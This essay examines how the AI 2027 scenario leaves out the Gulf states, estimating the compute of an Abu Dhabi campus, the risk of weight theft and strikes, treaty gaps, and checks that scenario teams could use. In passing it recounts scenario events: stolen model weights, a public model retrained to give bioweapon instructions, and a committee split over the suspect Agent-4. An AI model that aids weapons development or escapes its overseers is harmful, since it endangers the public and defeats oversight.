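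South Korea's government decides nothing in the story, although the country supplies something that the leaders can't easily replace. Dean expects shortages of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory to limit the production of AI chips, and he gives SK Hynix, a South Korean company, about 60% of the market for that memory. The Dutch government also decides nothing, although one company in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. The writers seem to have focused on suppliers that a rival might take by force, as China might take Taiwan, and to have assumed that the others would keep delivering.

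That assumption is reasonable for South Korea and the Netherlands, American treaty allies whose industries Washington already influences heavily. It is less safe for Abu Dhabi, which bought Chinese equipment until it got a better offer and now wants something in return for its money and land. Scenario writers would probably have overlooked several suppliers that attract little attention anyway, and the Gulf differs from the others mainly in bargaining more openly.

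For scenarios written since May 2025, the ranking of these reasons would probably change. The deals are public, so writers can no longer treat the export controls as a complete barrier. The strain on American grids is also better known, which makes it harder to justify assuming that power is easy to find at home. Counting compute by owner would move up the ranking, because it can leave out a Gulf project that is now at least under construction. A writer may still decide that only the front-runners matter, but since the campus announcement that is a judgement about the Gulf in particular.

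## What changes in a scenario when the Gulf is put in

*AI 2027* contains enough numbers for a reader to add a Gulf campus to the scenario, hold everything else fixed, and see which events change. The reader first has to express the campus's size in H100-equivalents, the unit Kokotajlo and colleagues use for everyone else's compute.

### How much compute the campus would hold

In late 2025 OpenBrain, the story's leading company, has 2.5 million H100-equivalents on 2 GW, or 0.8 kilowatts each. China's main site at Tianwan uses the same power per H100-equivalent in August 2027, with 5 million on 4 GW. At that rate the full 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi would hold 6.25 million, a quarter more than Tianwan, and its first 200 MW would hold 250,000. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million at the end of 2025.

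Counting chips instead of power triples the estimate. A GB300 needs about 2 kilowatts including its share of the server, so 200 MW can power about 100,000, the number reported for that phase. Elsewhere in the story, Kokotajlo and colleagues convert 60,000 smuggled GB300s into 450,000 H100-equivalents, or 7.5 each. At that rate, the 100,000 chips in Abu Dhabi would equal 750,000 H100-equivalents.

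Most of the gap probably comes from how chips are counted. Nvidia's GB300 "superchip" joins two GPUs to an ordinary processor, but people also use the name for a single GPU. The factor of 7.5 fits the pair, while 2 kilowatts fits one GPU. Correcting for this halves 750,000 to 375,000.

The rest probably comes from how analysts measure speed. Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers, and Nvidia improved the GB300 mainly on very short, 4-bit ones. Dean defines an H100-equivalent by total processing performance, which counts that improvement. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* compares chips by their 8-bit operations, which counts much less of it. By that measure, a GB300 GPU equals about 2.5 H100s, so 100,000 of them equal 250,000 H100s, close to Epoch AI's own estimate of 253,000 for the first 200 MW.

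Power use also counts against the higher figure. With 750,000 H100-equivalents, each would draw only 0.27 kilowatts, half of what Dean expects even for Nvidia's Rubin chips in 2027 and 2028. For comparison, the table includes a worldwide average from The Decoder. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports more than 15 million H100-equivalents on more than 10 GW.

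| Basis for the conversion | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent | First 200 MW | Full 5 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's fleet in late 2025 | 0.8 | 250,000 | 6.25 million |
| Worldwide average, January 2026 | About 0.67 | 300,000 | 7.5 million |
| Dean's average for 2027 | 0.55 | 364,000 | 9.1 million |
| 7.5 per GB300 | 0.27 | 750,000 | 18.75 million |

The choice of conversion rate can determine whether the Abu Dhabi campus has more compute than OpenBrain. Tianwan has 60% of China's compute, and China has 10% of the world's, so the world total in August 2027 is about 83 million H100-equivalents and OpenBrain's fifth is about 16.7 million. The rate in the last row would put the campus above OpenBrain. The 0.8 kilowatt rate gives it 7.5% of the world total, which is large but far below OpenBrain's share. The rest of this section uses the 0.8 kilowatt rate, although a campus still growing in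 2028 would get more efficient chips.

### Who holds the deciding share

Compute matters most in the slowdown ending. In November 2027 the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct American industry, to give OpenBrain the compute of five rival companies. OpenBrain's share of compute rises to 50%, five times that of the Chinese project, DeepCent. The two projects' AIs are about equally capable by December, and OpenBrain pulls ahead mainly because it has more compute. By February 2028 its AIs speed up research 200-fold and China's 150-fold.

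If part of OpenBrain's 50% share of compute is in the Gulf, the host government might withhold it or, in the extreme case, let China use it. The table shows how far either would shrink OpenBrain's fivefold advantage.

| Gulf capacity | Share of world compute | Advantage if the host withholds it | Advantage if China gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 MW | 0.3% | 5.0 times | 4.8 times |
| 1 GW | 1.5% | 4.9 times | 4.2 times |
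| 5 GW | 7.5% | 4.3 times | 2.4 times |

Only the full campus would make a big difference, and it can't be ready within the scenario's timeline. Epoch AI's median date for the first gigawatt is January 2028. The Gulf could therefore shift the balance slightly at most, and only if Abu Dhabi gave its chips to Beijing.

Legal limits are a more realistic problem than a Gulf state changing sides. The president can use the Defense Production Act against American companies, but he would have trouble applying it to chips that G42 owns in Abu Dhabi. He could order a rival company to give up its lease, but G42 would still have to agree to take OpenBrain as a customer. A small Gulf site would probably not affect the plot, because it would join the 20% of the world's compute that is American but too scattered or hard to secure for OpenBrain to absorb.

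### Where thieves could get the weights

China steals the weights of Agent-2, the numbers the model learned in training, through a series of quick raids on GB300 servers running copies of it. Every site that runs the model needs a copy of the weights, so each new site gives spies another place to try to steal them.

After the theft, OpenBrain closes most of the fast connections out of its data centres, but the sites that train models still have to exchange weights. A campus in Abu Dhabi would depend on undersea cables for that exchange. Washington also requires security clearances for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models, and the company sidelines some of its foreign staff. Emirati technicians in a building run by a G42 company would be hard to fit into that system. Washington would probably keep the secret models at home and let the Gulf site serve customers.

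A Gulf site that served customers would still help OpenBrain. Dean expects the leading company to have about 12 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2027 and to use 18% of them, roughly 2.2 million, to serve customers. A 1 GW site in the Gulf could take over more than half of that work, freeing chips at home for research.

But the public model is dangerous too. In July 2027 OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, and outside evaluators retrain it to give amateurs detailed instructions for a biological weapon. The government believes terrorists who got hold of the weights might be able to destroy civilisation. The model is fairly safe only while it stays on OpenBrain's servers. If some of those servers were in Abu Dhabi, its safety would depend partly on Emirati guards.

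A thief also needs far less compute to run a model than to train one. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 at 30 times human speed on 6% of its compute. Dean measures capacity for running models by how fast chips can read their memory, and gives OpenBrain the equivalent of 800,000 H100s for this work in early 2027. He counts a B200, the Nvidia chip before the GB300, as 2.2 H100s on this measure. If the GB300 is no better, the 100,000 chips in the first 200 MW could run about 55,000 copies. Using the story's conversion, those copies would do the work of nearly 14,000 of the best human programmers, each sped up 30 times.

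The owner of such a site wouldn't catch up with OpenBrain, because experiments also need a lot of compute. But a government with the weights and 0.3% of the world's compute would have a formidable force of AI hackers and programmers. Shares of world compute indicate who can build the best model, but they badly understate what a small site could do with a stolen one. A small Gulf site could therefore matter most in a scenario where weights are stolen.

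### Which sites an enemy could hit

In the story, American strikes on Chinese data centres are a last resort, and the people who argue in October against a slowdown treat such strikes as extreme and unlikely. OpenBrain's campuses are all in the United States, so China can't bomb one without attacking the American mainland. A campus in the Gulf would give China a target that could be hit with less risk of nuclear war, and China might not need to carry out the attack itself.

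The attacks of 2026 happened for more ordinary reasons than those in the story. Iran had no leading AI project to protect, and it damaged Amazon's data centres during a war that had other causes. Amazon's service was still disrupted six months later. In the story, it takes six months to get from Agent-3, the superhuman programmer, to Agent-4, the superhuman researcher.

In AI 2027, the best ways for American hackers to sabotage the well-guarded site at Tianwan by February 2028 are through the supply of new chips, the few people involved, and the power and other resources it needs from outside. A site in Abu Dhabi would have the same weak points and would be within range of Iranian drones, so an attacker who couldn't get through a reinforced roof could still hit the substation.

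Losing 200 MW would barely slow OpenBrain, but the attack might have political effects. The committee that oversees OpenBrain splits 6–4 over Agent-4, so two members switching sides would change the result. An attack on an American data centre that September could make some members more afraid of falling behind, or more willing to stop. Other shocks, such as a stock market crash or a war over Taiwan, could do the same, so this is a better argument for adding some crisis to the story than for adding the Gulf in particular.

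### Who can withhold money or power

A Gulf fund's refusal to invest could do the most damage early in the story. OpenBrain is valued at $1 trillion in 2025 and might want Abu Dhabi's money then, but Dean expects the leading company's revenue to cover its computing costs from 2026 onwards. By February 2028 OpenBrain is valued at $10 trillion and does not need that money, because a fraction of a percent of its shares would pay for the car factories it wants to convert to robot production.

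Control of the electricity supply would give the host government more leverage as the site grew. In August 2027, switching off 1 GW used by OpenBrain would remove 7.5% of the company's compute, and switching off 5 GW would remove 37%. The government probably wouldn't do this openly. It could delay a grid connection or claim that the desalination plant needed repairs.

In the scenario, the White House gives Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand limited access to Agent-3 in August 2027, to build goodwill for a possible conflict. The UAE isn't part of the intelligence alliance those countries share with the US, but it could ask for the same access in return for more electricity. A writer who included the UAE would have to decide whether Washington agreed, and what Abu Dhabi did with the model.

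The compute forecast for *Europe 2031*, a later scenario, similarly argues that foreign companies and governments will hesitate to cut off a continent that owns a meaningful share of the world's compute. It also mentions the UAE and Saudi Arabia as countries that would get fewer American chips if Europe bought more. The Gulf states make no decisions in the forecast, but they appear as competitors for scarce chips.

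### Who has to sign the treaty

In July 2028 the United States and China agree to replace their AI chips with new ones that can run only AIs that obey the treaty. Neither country has to find every old chip, because once a large majority of the chips on both sides run the new AIs, anyone who wanted to break the treaty would first have to win a civil war at home.

That reasoning doesn't hold for a third country. If G42 owns the old chips in Abu Dhabi, the American government can't simply swap them, and Chinese inspectors can't enter the building without Emirati permission. The UAE could sign the treaty itself, or the American government could promise on its behalf and hope it cooperates. Kokotajlo and colleagues leave this question open. About a fifth of the world's compute in August 2027 is in neither American nor Chinese hands, but the treaty covers only the two countries' chips.

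The treaty in the story is meant to survive each country hiding a cluster with, for example, 5% of its earlier compute. The full Abu Dhabi campus would have about 11% of American companies' combined compute in August 2027, and its first gigawatt about 2%. The first gigawatt is therefore within that margin, but the full 5 GW is well outside it. China would have good reason to insist on inspecting the full campus, since everyone would know it was there.

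### American compute abroad

A defender of the story can reply that the Gulf sites are American compute in another country. Nvidia designs the chips, the Commerce Department licenses them, and companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft run the models. On this view, the campus is already part of the 70% of world compute that American companies have, and naming Abu Dhabi would add detail to the story without changing its ending.

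Soliman's report for the Middle East Institute, *From Crude to Compute* (2025), supports this reply. He expects the Gulf to become the third major centre of compute after the United States and China, but describes it as "commercially and technically aligned with American firms" and as adding to American capacity. He thinks the Gulf states could receive 5–10% of the world's new AI GPUs over the next decade. He also thinks the United States and the Gulf depend on each other, because America needs energy and capital and the Gulf needs chips and skilled people.

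Soliman also explains why the Gulf states can't easily change suppliers. Huawei's best chip is about a generation, or two to three years, behind Nvidia's, and China can't yet make enough advanced chips to fill gigawatt sites abroad. He warns that Beijing may close the gap within a few years. The report argues for closer ties, and the General Catalyst Institute, the policy arm of an American investment firm, paid for it, so his optimism warrants some caution.

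Renting is also normal in the industry. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI relies on computing capacity rented from other companies, mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave in 2026. None of these companies decides what OpenAI's models do. G42 would be another supplier, but the only one of the four outside the reach of American courts and emergency laws.

*Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025), a preprint by two Accenture employees, treats control over AI as a matter of degree. In their view, it depends on who owns the data centres, who makes the chips and who controls access to the software, and keeping data inside a country is not enough. By this standard the UAE would have only modest control over an American-run site in Abu Dhabi, which favours the defender.

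### Swing states

The UAE and Saudi Arabia are arguably swing states that could lean towards either Washington or Beijing. They can't match America or China in designing chips or building the best models, so they try to make themselves hard to replace as suppliers of money, electricity and data centre sites. They side with Washington for now because it has the better technology, but they have reasons to shift towards Beijing if America seems to be losing or demands too much.

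There is some evidence that the UAE and Saudi Arabia want to keep working with both American and Chinese partners. When G42 gave up its Chinese investments, they went to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi fund that Sheikh Tahnoon oversees. The Emirati telecoms company e& works with both Huawei and Microsoft. Saudi state funds have kept investing in Chinese AI companies, and Huawei runs a cloud service in the kingdom. This shows that the two countries' choice of partner depends on what each partner offers, but not that either country would let China use American chips.

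The mathematical model in Singh and Sengupta helps explain what could make the Gulf states move. A government chooses how open to be to foreign partners, on a scale from 0 to 1. As openness increases, its benefits level off, while the harm from being exposed to pressure grows steadily. The best level of openness is O = (1 − α)g/(λp) − 1/k, where g is the size of the benefits, k sets how quickly they level off, p is the harm from exposure, λ is how much the government fears that harm, and α is the weight it gives to independence. If Washington threatens to cut off chips, p rises and the best level of openness falls. Threats meant to keep a partner aligned can therefore give it a reason to rely on Washington less. The model treats all foreign partners as one, so it can't show whether a government would move towards China or just towards self-reliance.

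In *AI 2027*, Washington creates this kind of pressure itself by tightening export controls in late 2027, while OpenBrain needs every chip it can get. A president in that position might well divert Abu Dhabi's next chip shipment to Texas, and the UAE would lose its main reason for loyalty.

Whether the Gulf would act as a swing state or as American territory depends largely on timing. Washington's leverage over Abu Dhabi comes mostly from its control over next year's chips. If everyone expects the race to end within months, that leverage shrinks, and what matters is who controls the chips already installed. That helps the host country, but on the story's dates it would have only a few hundred megawatts installed, so the defender is right about the ending unless someone steals model weights from a Gulf site.

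A scenario with later dates would make the Gulf more important only if the Gulf built faster than the rest of the world. The full 5 GW campus would be about 8% of the 62 GW that Dean expects AI to use worldwide at the end of 2027. If the world total doubled by the end of 2029, the campus would be only 4%. A slower race would also give Washington several more generations of chips to offer or withhold.

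The Gulf would therefore have the most power to change the ending if it had several gigawatts in operation, G42 or Humain owned the chips, and the race was close enough for 5% of world compute to matter. It would also need either Chinese chips good enough to replace Nvidia's or a race that would end before its American chips wore out. If American companies owned the chips and kept their best models at home, and China still couldn't supply gigawatt sites, the Gulf's data centers would remain American compute abroad, even at 5 GW. In late 2026 the Gulf's capacity was tiny and China couldn't supply gigawatt sites, but Epoch AI thought G42 would probably own the chips at Stargate UAE.

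## Checks that would have found the missing region

Before publishing, a scenario team can look for missing countries by listing who controls each scarce input, sorting compute by owner, location and licensing authority, asking people from regions the draft leaves out to review it, and turning its background assumptions into questions with specific dates. Each check would take a small team days or weeks.

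A fair test of each check is whether it would have identified the Gulf from facts already public on 3 April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared. Anyone running this test in 2026 is susceptible to hindsight bias, which the CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen*, a text on intelligence analysis, also attributes to critics of intelligence failures.

### Who controls each scarce input

The team lists the inputs that the story's leading companies need in large amounts. For each input, it names the main suppliers and then the places where companies would turn if those suppliers fell short. It gives every country it has named either a role in the story or a written reason for its absence.

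| Input | Main suppliers in April 2025 | Where companies might turn next |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, Taiwan's TSMC, South Korea's SK Hynix | Samsung and Micron for memory, nobody of TSMC's size for manufacturing |
| Power | American utilities | Countries with energy to spare, such as the Gulf states and Norway |
| Capital | American technology companies | Sovereign wealth funds, such as those of the Gulf, Norway and Singapore |
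| Sites | American states and counties | Countries where one government controls land, permits and the grid, such as the UAE |

No Gulf state is among the main suppliers, so a team that looked only at those suppliers would have written much the same scenario as Kokotajlo and colleagues. The Gulf comes up only when the team asks about alternatives.

The case is clearest for capital. Dean expects xAI to spend around $30 billion on AI servers in 2025, and its total hardware spending to reach about $100 billion by 2027. He attributes this to "decent AI revenue" and Elon Musk's backing. But he expects the leading AI company to earn only $14 billion in 2025. A smaller rival could hardly pay $30 billion from its sales, so most of the money had to come from investors. A team that asked which investors could afford it would soon have reached Abu Dhabi's MGX, which already owned OpenAI shares and had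 joined Stargate.

Power would have been a weaker clue, since Dean thought the United States could supply 50 GW by itself. In April 2025, this check would therefore have identified the Gulf as a source of money, and only perhaps as a place for data centres.

### Where the chips are and who licenses them

For this check, the team divides the world's AI chips into groups and records each group's owner, its location and the government that must approve its sale. It then splits any large remainder until it can name who is in it, or admits that it doesn't know.

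Dean's "rest of the world" owned about 765,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. He thinks Chinese companies used half of them, which leaves about 380,000. The Saudi university order reported in the press, for at least 3,000 H100s, would account for less than 1% of that remainder. The American limit for the UAE, about 50,000 H100s through the end of 2027, equals 1% of what Dean expected the rest of the world to own by then. A table based on these figures would have listed the Gulf with a very small number.

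Recording the licensing authority would have been more useful. A single US government department set the 50,000 limit, and a new administration could change it. In November 2025 the department cleared G42 alone for up to 35,000 GB300s, equivalent to about 87,500 H100s at 2.5 H100s per GB300. A team in April could not have known that, but it would have known to watch the limit for changes.

The same exercise would have exposed a discrepancy in *AI 2027*. The story doesn't say who holds 20% of the world's compute in August 2027, nearly 17 million H100-equivalents. Dean expects users in the rest of the world to have 11%, or 11 million, at the end of that year. If both figures were right, those users would have to lose about a third of their compute in four months while the world total kept growing. Loose rounding may explain the discrepancy, but it was easy to miss because the story didn't name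 the holders of the remaining compute.

People also tend to underestimate what a catch-all category contains. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) studied this with diagrams of the reasons a car might not start, and *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives some of the results. Students who saw the full diagram attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw a diagram without three of the six named causes, including ignition faults. That group should have put 46.8% under "other", but its figure only doubled, to about 16%. Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience did little better. Dean's "rest of the world" is a similar catch-all, although world politics is very different from a car.

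Anyone filling in such a table now has better data. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* describes estimates of chips by owner, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a database that uses customs and production records to estimate which countries the chips are in. Forecasts can still use a catch-all category, though. The compute forecast for *Europe 2031* divides the world into only Europe, the United States, China and "the rest of the world".

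### Reviewers from the regions left out

The team lists the regions whose governments make no decisions in the draft and finds at least two reviewers from each, because one person may overstate their own country's importance. It asks the reviewers what their governments and companies would do at each date in the story. The team records every suggestion and why it accepted or rejected it.

About a hundred people from companies, nonprofits, universities and governments commented on *AI 2027* before publication, and Dean was in touch with a specialist on the UAE's AI sector. Knowing the right person evidently doesn't guarantee that a scenario will cover a region, so the team has to ask about the region directly.

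The Centre for Future Generations held structured feedback sessions with independent experts on its scenarios, which is a good model to follow. But it sought varied expertise in advanced AI and exchanged views with other scenario teams, including the *AI 2027* team. Experts chosen for their knowledge of AI may all overlook the same countries.

Readers in other countries notice different things. In an online discussion of the compute forecast, a commenter wrote that friends in South Korea had repeatedly found it unserious for ignoring Chinese chip production. A reply pointed out that the forecast did estimate China's domestic production, smuggling and legal purchases. The complaint was partly mistaken, but it showed the team where foreign readers would stop trusting the text.

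In April 2025, a reviewer who worked in Abu Dhabi would almost certainly have mentioned MGX, G42, Microsoft's stake in G42 and the US limits on chip sales. Asking such a reviewer was probably the most reliable of the four checks for finding the Gulf, though it would not have revealed the 5 GW campus, which was not yet public.

There is no good experimental evidence that such reviewers improve scenarios. A literature search in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) found only three experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgement. All three used students, and they tested confidence and framing, not the choice of reviewers.

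### Assumptions as dated questions

A scenario rests on assumptions, such as that American companies will build their computers in America. The team collects these assumptions, rewrites each as a question with a date and a way to settle it, and assigns a probability. The table shows some questions that a team could have written on 3 April 2025.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does a foreign state fund own shares in a leading American AI company? | Yes, already true |
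| Will an American AI company announce a site of 1 GW or more abroad by the end of 2025? | Yes, in May 2025 |
| Will Washington approve over 50,000 H100-equivalents for one company in a country under its limits by the end of 2025? | Yes, in November 2025 |
| Will AI data centres in the United States draw at least 50 GW at the end of 2027? | Open |

Answering the question about shares would have led a forecaster to MGX. The other two don't name a region, but a forecaster would have had to list the countries where such a site or sale might happen. Low probabilities would have been reasonable for both. The questions would still have been useful, because within two months of publication the team would have learned from the one about foreign sites that an assumption had failed. This check misses assumptions the team hasn't noticed, because nobody would write questions about them.

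Kokotajlo and colleagues invited sceptics to bet against them. One of the first two bets they confirmed is on whether AI will reach their superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028, and the other is on whether *AI 2027* will prove as accurate by April 2028 as Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario. Both have dates and judges, but neither would show whether the compute ended up in the expected country.

Randomised research supports training forecasters for this kind of question. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, ran a two-year contest on world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. In the first year they randomly assigned people to about 45 minutes of training in building scenarios, the same amount in probability, or no training. They graded everyone by the Brier score, the sum of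 the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst).

Scenario training beat no training, and probability training beat both, but the differences were small. Among people working alone, average scores for forecasts made in a question's first week were 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training (lower is better). In the middle weeks, the untrained and scenario groups both scored 0.40, while the probability group scored 0.36. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2023) report that less than an hour of training in avoiding common errors improved accuracy by 6 to 11% over a control group, across four years of such tournaments.

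The questions in the Mellers experiment stayed open for an average of 102 days. That is long enough to cover the weeks between *AI 2027* and the Abu Dhabi announcement, but it provides little evidence about forecasts for 2028. Both studies also tested training rather than whether writing questions helps a team find a missing country.

### What a false alarm costs

A writer working from the list of scarce inputs would have picked out Kuwait as readily as the UAE, because the two have much the same resources. Giving Kuwait a part in the scenario would have been wrong, at least up to the end of 2026.

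Norway is a less clear case. It has hydropower and a huge state fund, so it also appears twice in the table of inputs. The Ghana Report's *Forget GDP. Meet GDI*, an article in a minor outlet, describes a 2025 Epoch AI estimate that ranked Norway behind only the United States, China and the EU in AI compute. Norway probably deserved a mention more than the UAE did, judging by chips already installed. But hosting chips doesn't make a country a political actor, and a writer could reasonably have judged that Norway would cooperate with whatever its American allies decided.

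A researcher could look into ten flagged countries in six weeks, spending three days on each. Including all ten in the scenario would take far more work, because ten countries with two options each can act in 1,024 different combinations. Most flagged countries should therefore stay in a log, with a condition for moving them into the scenario. For Kuwait, the condition might be an order for more than 100 MW of AI chips. In April 2025, the UAE would have met a similar condition based on investment, through MGX.

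### What scenarios do to people's judgement

Thinking hard about a possible hub can also make it seem too likely. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had political experts imagine ways Canada might break up and possible futures for Japan's economy. According to *Mind Wide Open*, the economist Bryan Caplan's summary in Bet On It, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise, but afterwards the average expert's probabilities for Canada's possible futures totalled 158%. The exercise also made the forecasts less accurate, because experts raised their estimates for events that never happened.

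Open-minded specialists in the topic made the biggest errors, and they are the people a scenario team would most want as reviewers. A team can easily correct probabilities that add up to more than 100% by dividing each one by the total, which would turn a 16% chance of a Kuwaiti hub into about 10%. Mellers and colleagues warned against this mistake in their scenario training, which may be one reason the training improved accuracy while Tetlock's exercise reduced it.

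Other experiments conflict on whether scenarios make people more or less certain. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, suggests that scenarios use one bias to counter another. People tend to judge a detailed story more likely than a vague one, and this error can reduce their overconfidence in a single forecast. According to Phadnis and colleagues, his MBA students gave wider ranges for quantities such as profit margins after using scenarios, but he had no control group. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) did have one, and their psychology undergraduates became more confident in fifty-year forecasts of quantities such as world population.

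Companies adopted scenario planning largely because Royal Dutch Shell, which began using it in the late 1960s, responded well to the sudden rise in oil prices in 1973. By 1981, 38% of Fortune 1000 companies reported using it. But Shell is a single case, and its experience can't show how it would have done without scenarios. A later study linked scenario planning with faster growth and higher profits, but stronger firms may be more likely to plan this way. Schoemaker himself called the evidence of the method's usefulness "anecdotal".

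Phadnis and colleagues tested it on working experts, including company heads and government planners, judging real American transport projects over a 30-year horizon. In two of their three field studies, the experts rated each project before the workshop, after working through one scenario, and after seeing the assessments from all the scenarios. At a state transport department, 55% of the ratings changed, and at an ocean port 69% did. Average confidence at the port barely moved, from 0.811 to 0.814. These workshops had no control group either.

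The experts' overall confidence stayed the same, but they became more favourable to projects that did well in the scenario they had used and less favourable to those that did badly. If officials respond to AI scenarios in the same way, a scenario set entirely in the United States and China would give them no reason to change their minds about a data centre in Abu Dhabi.
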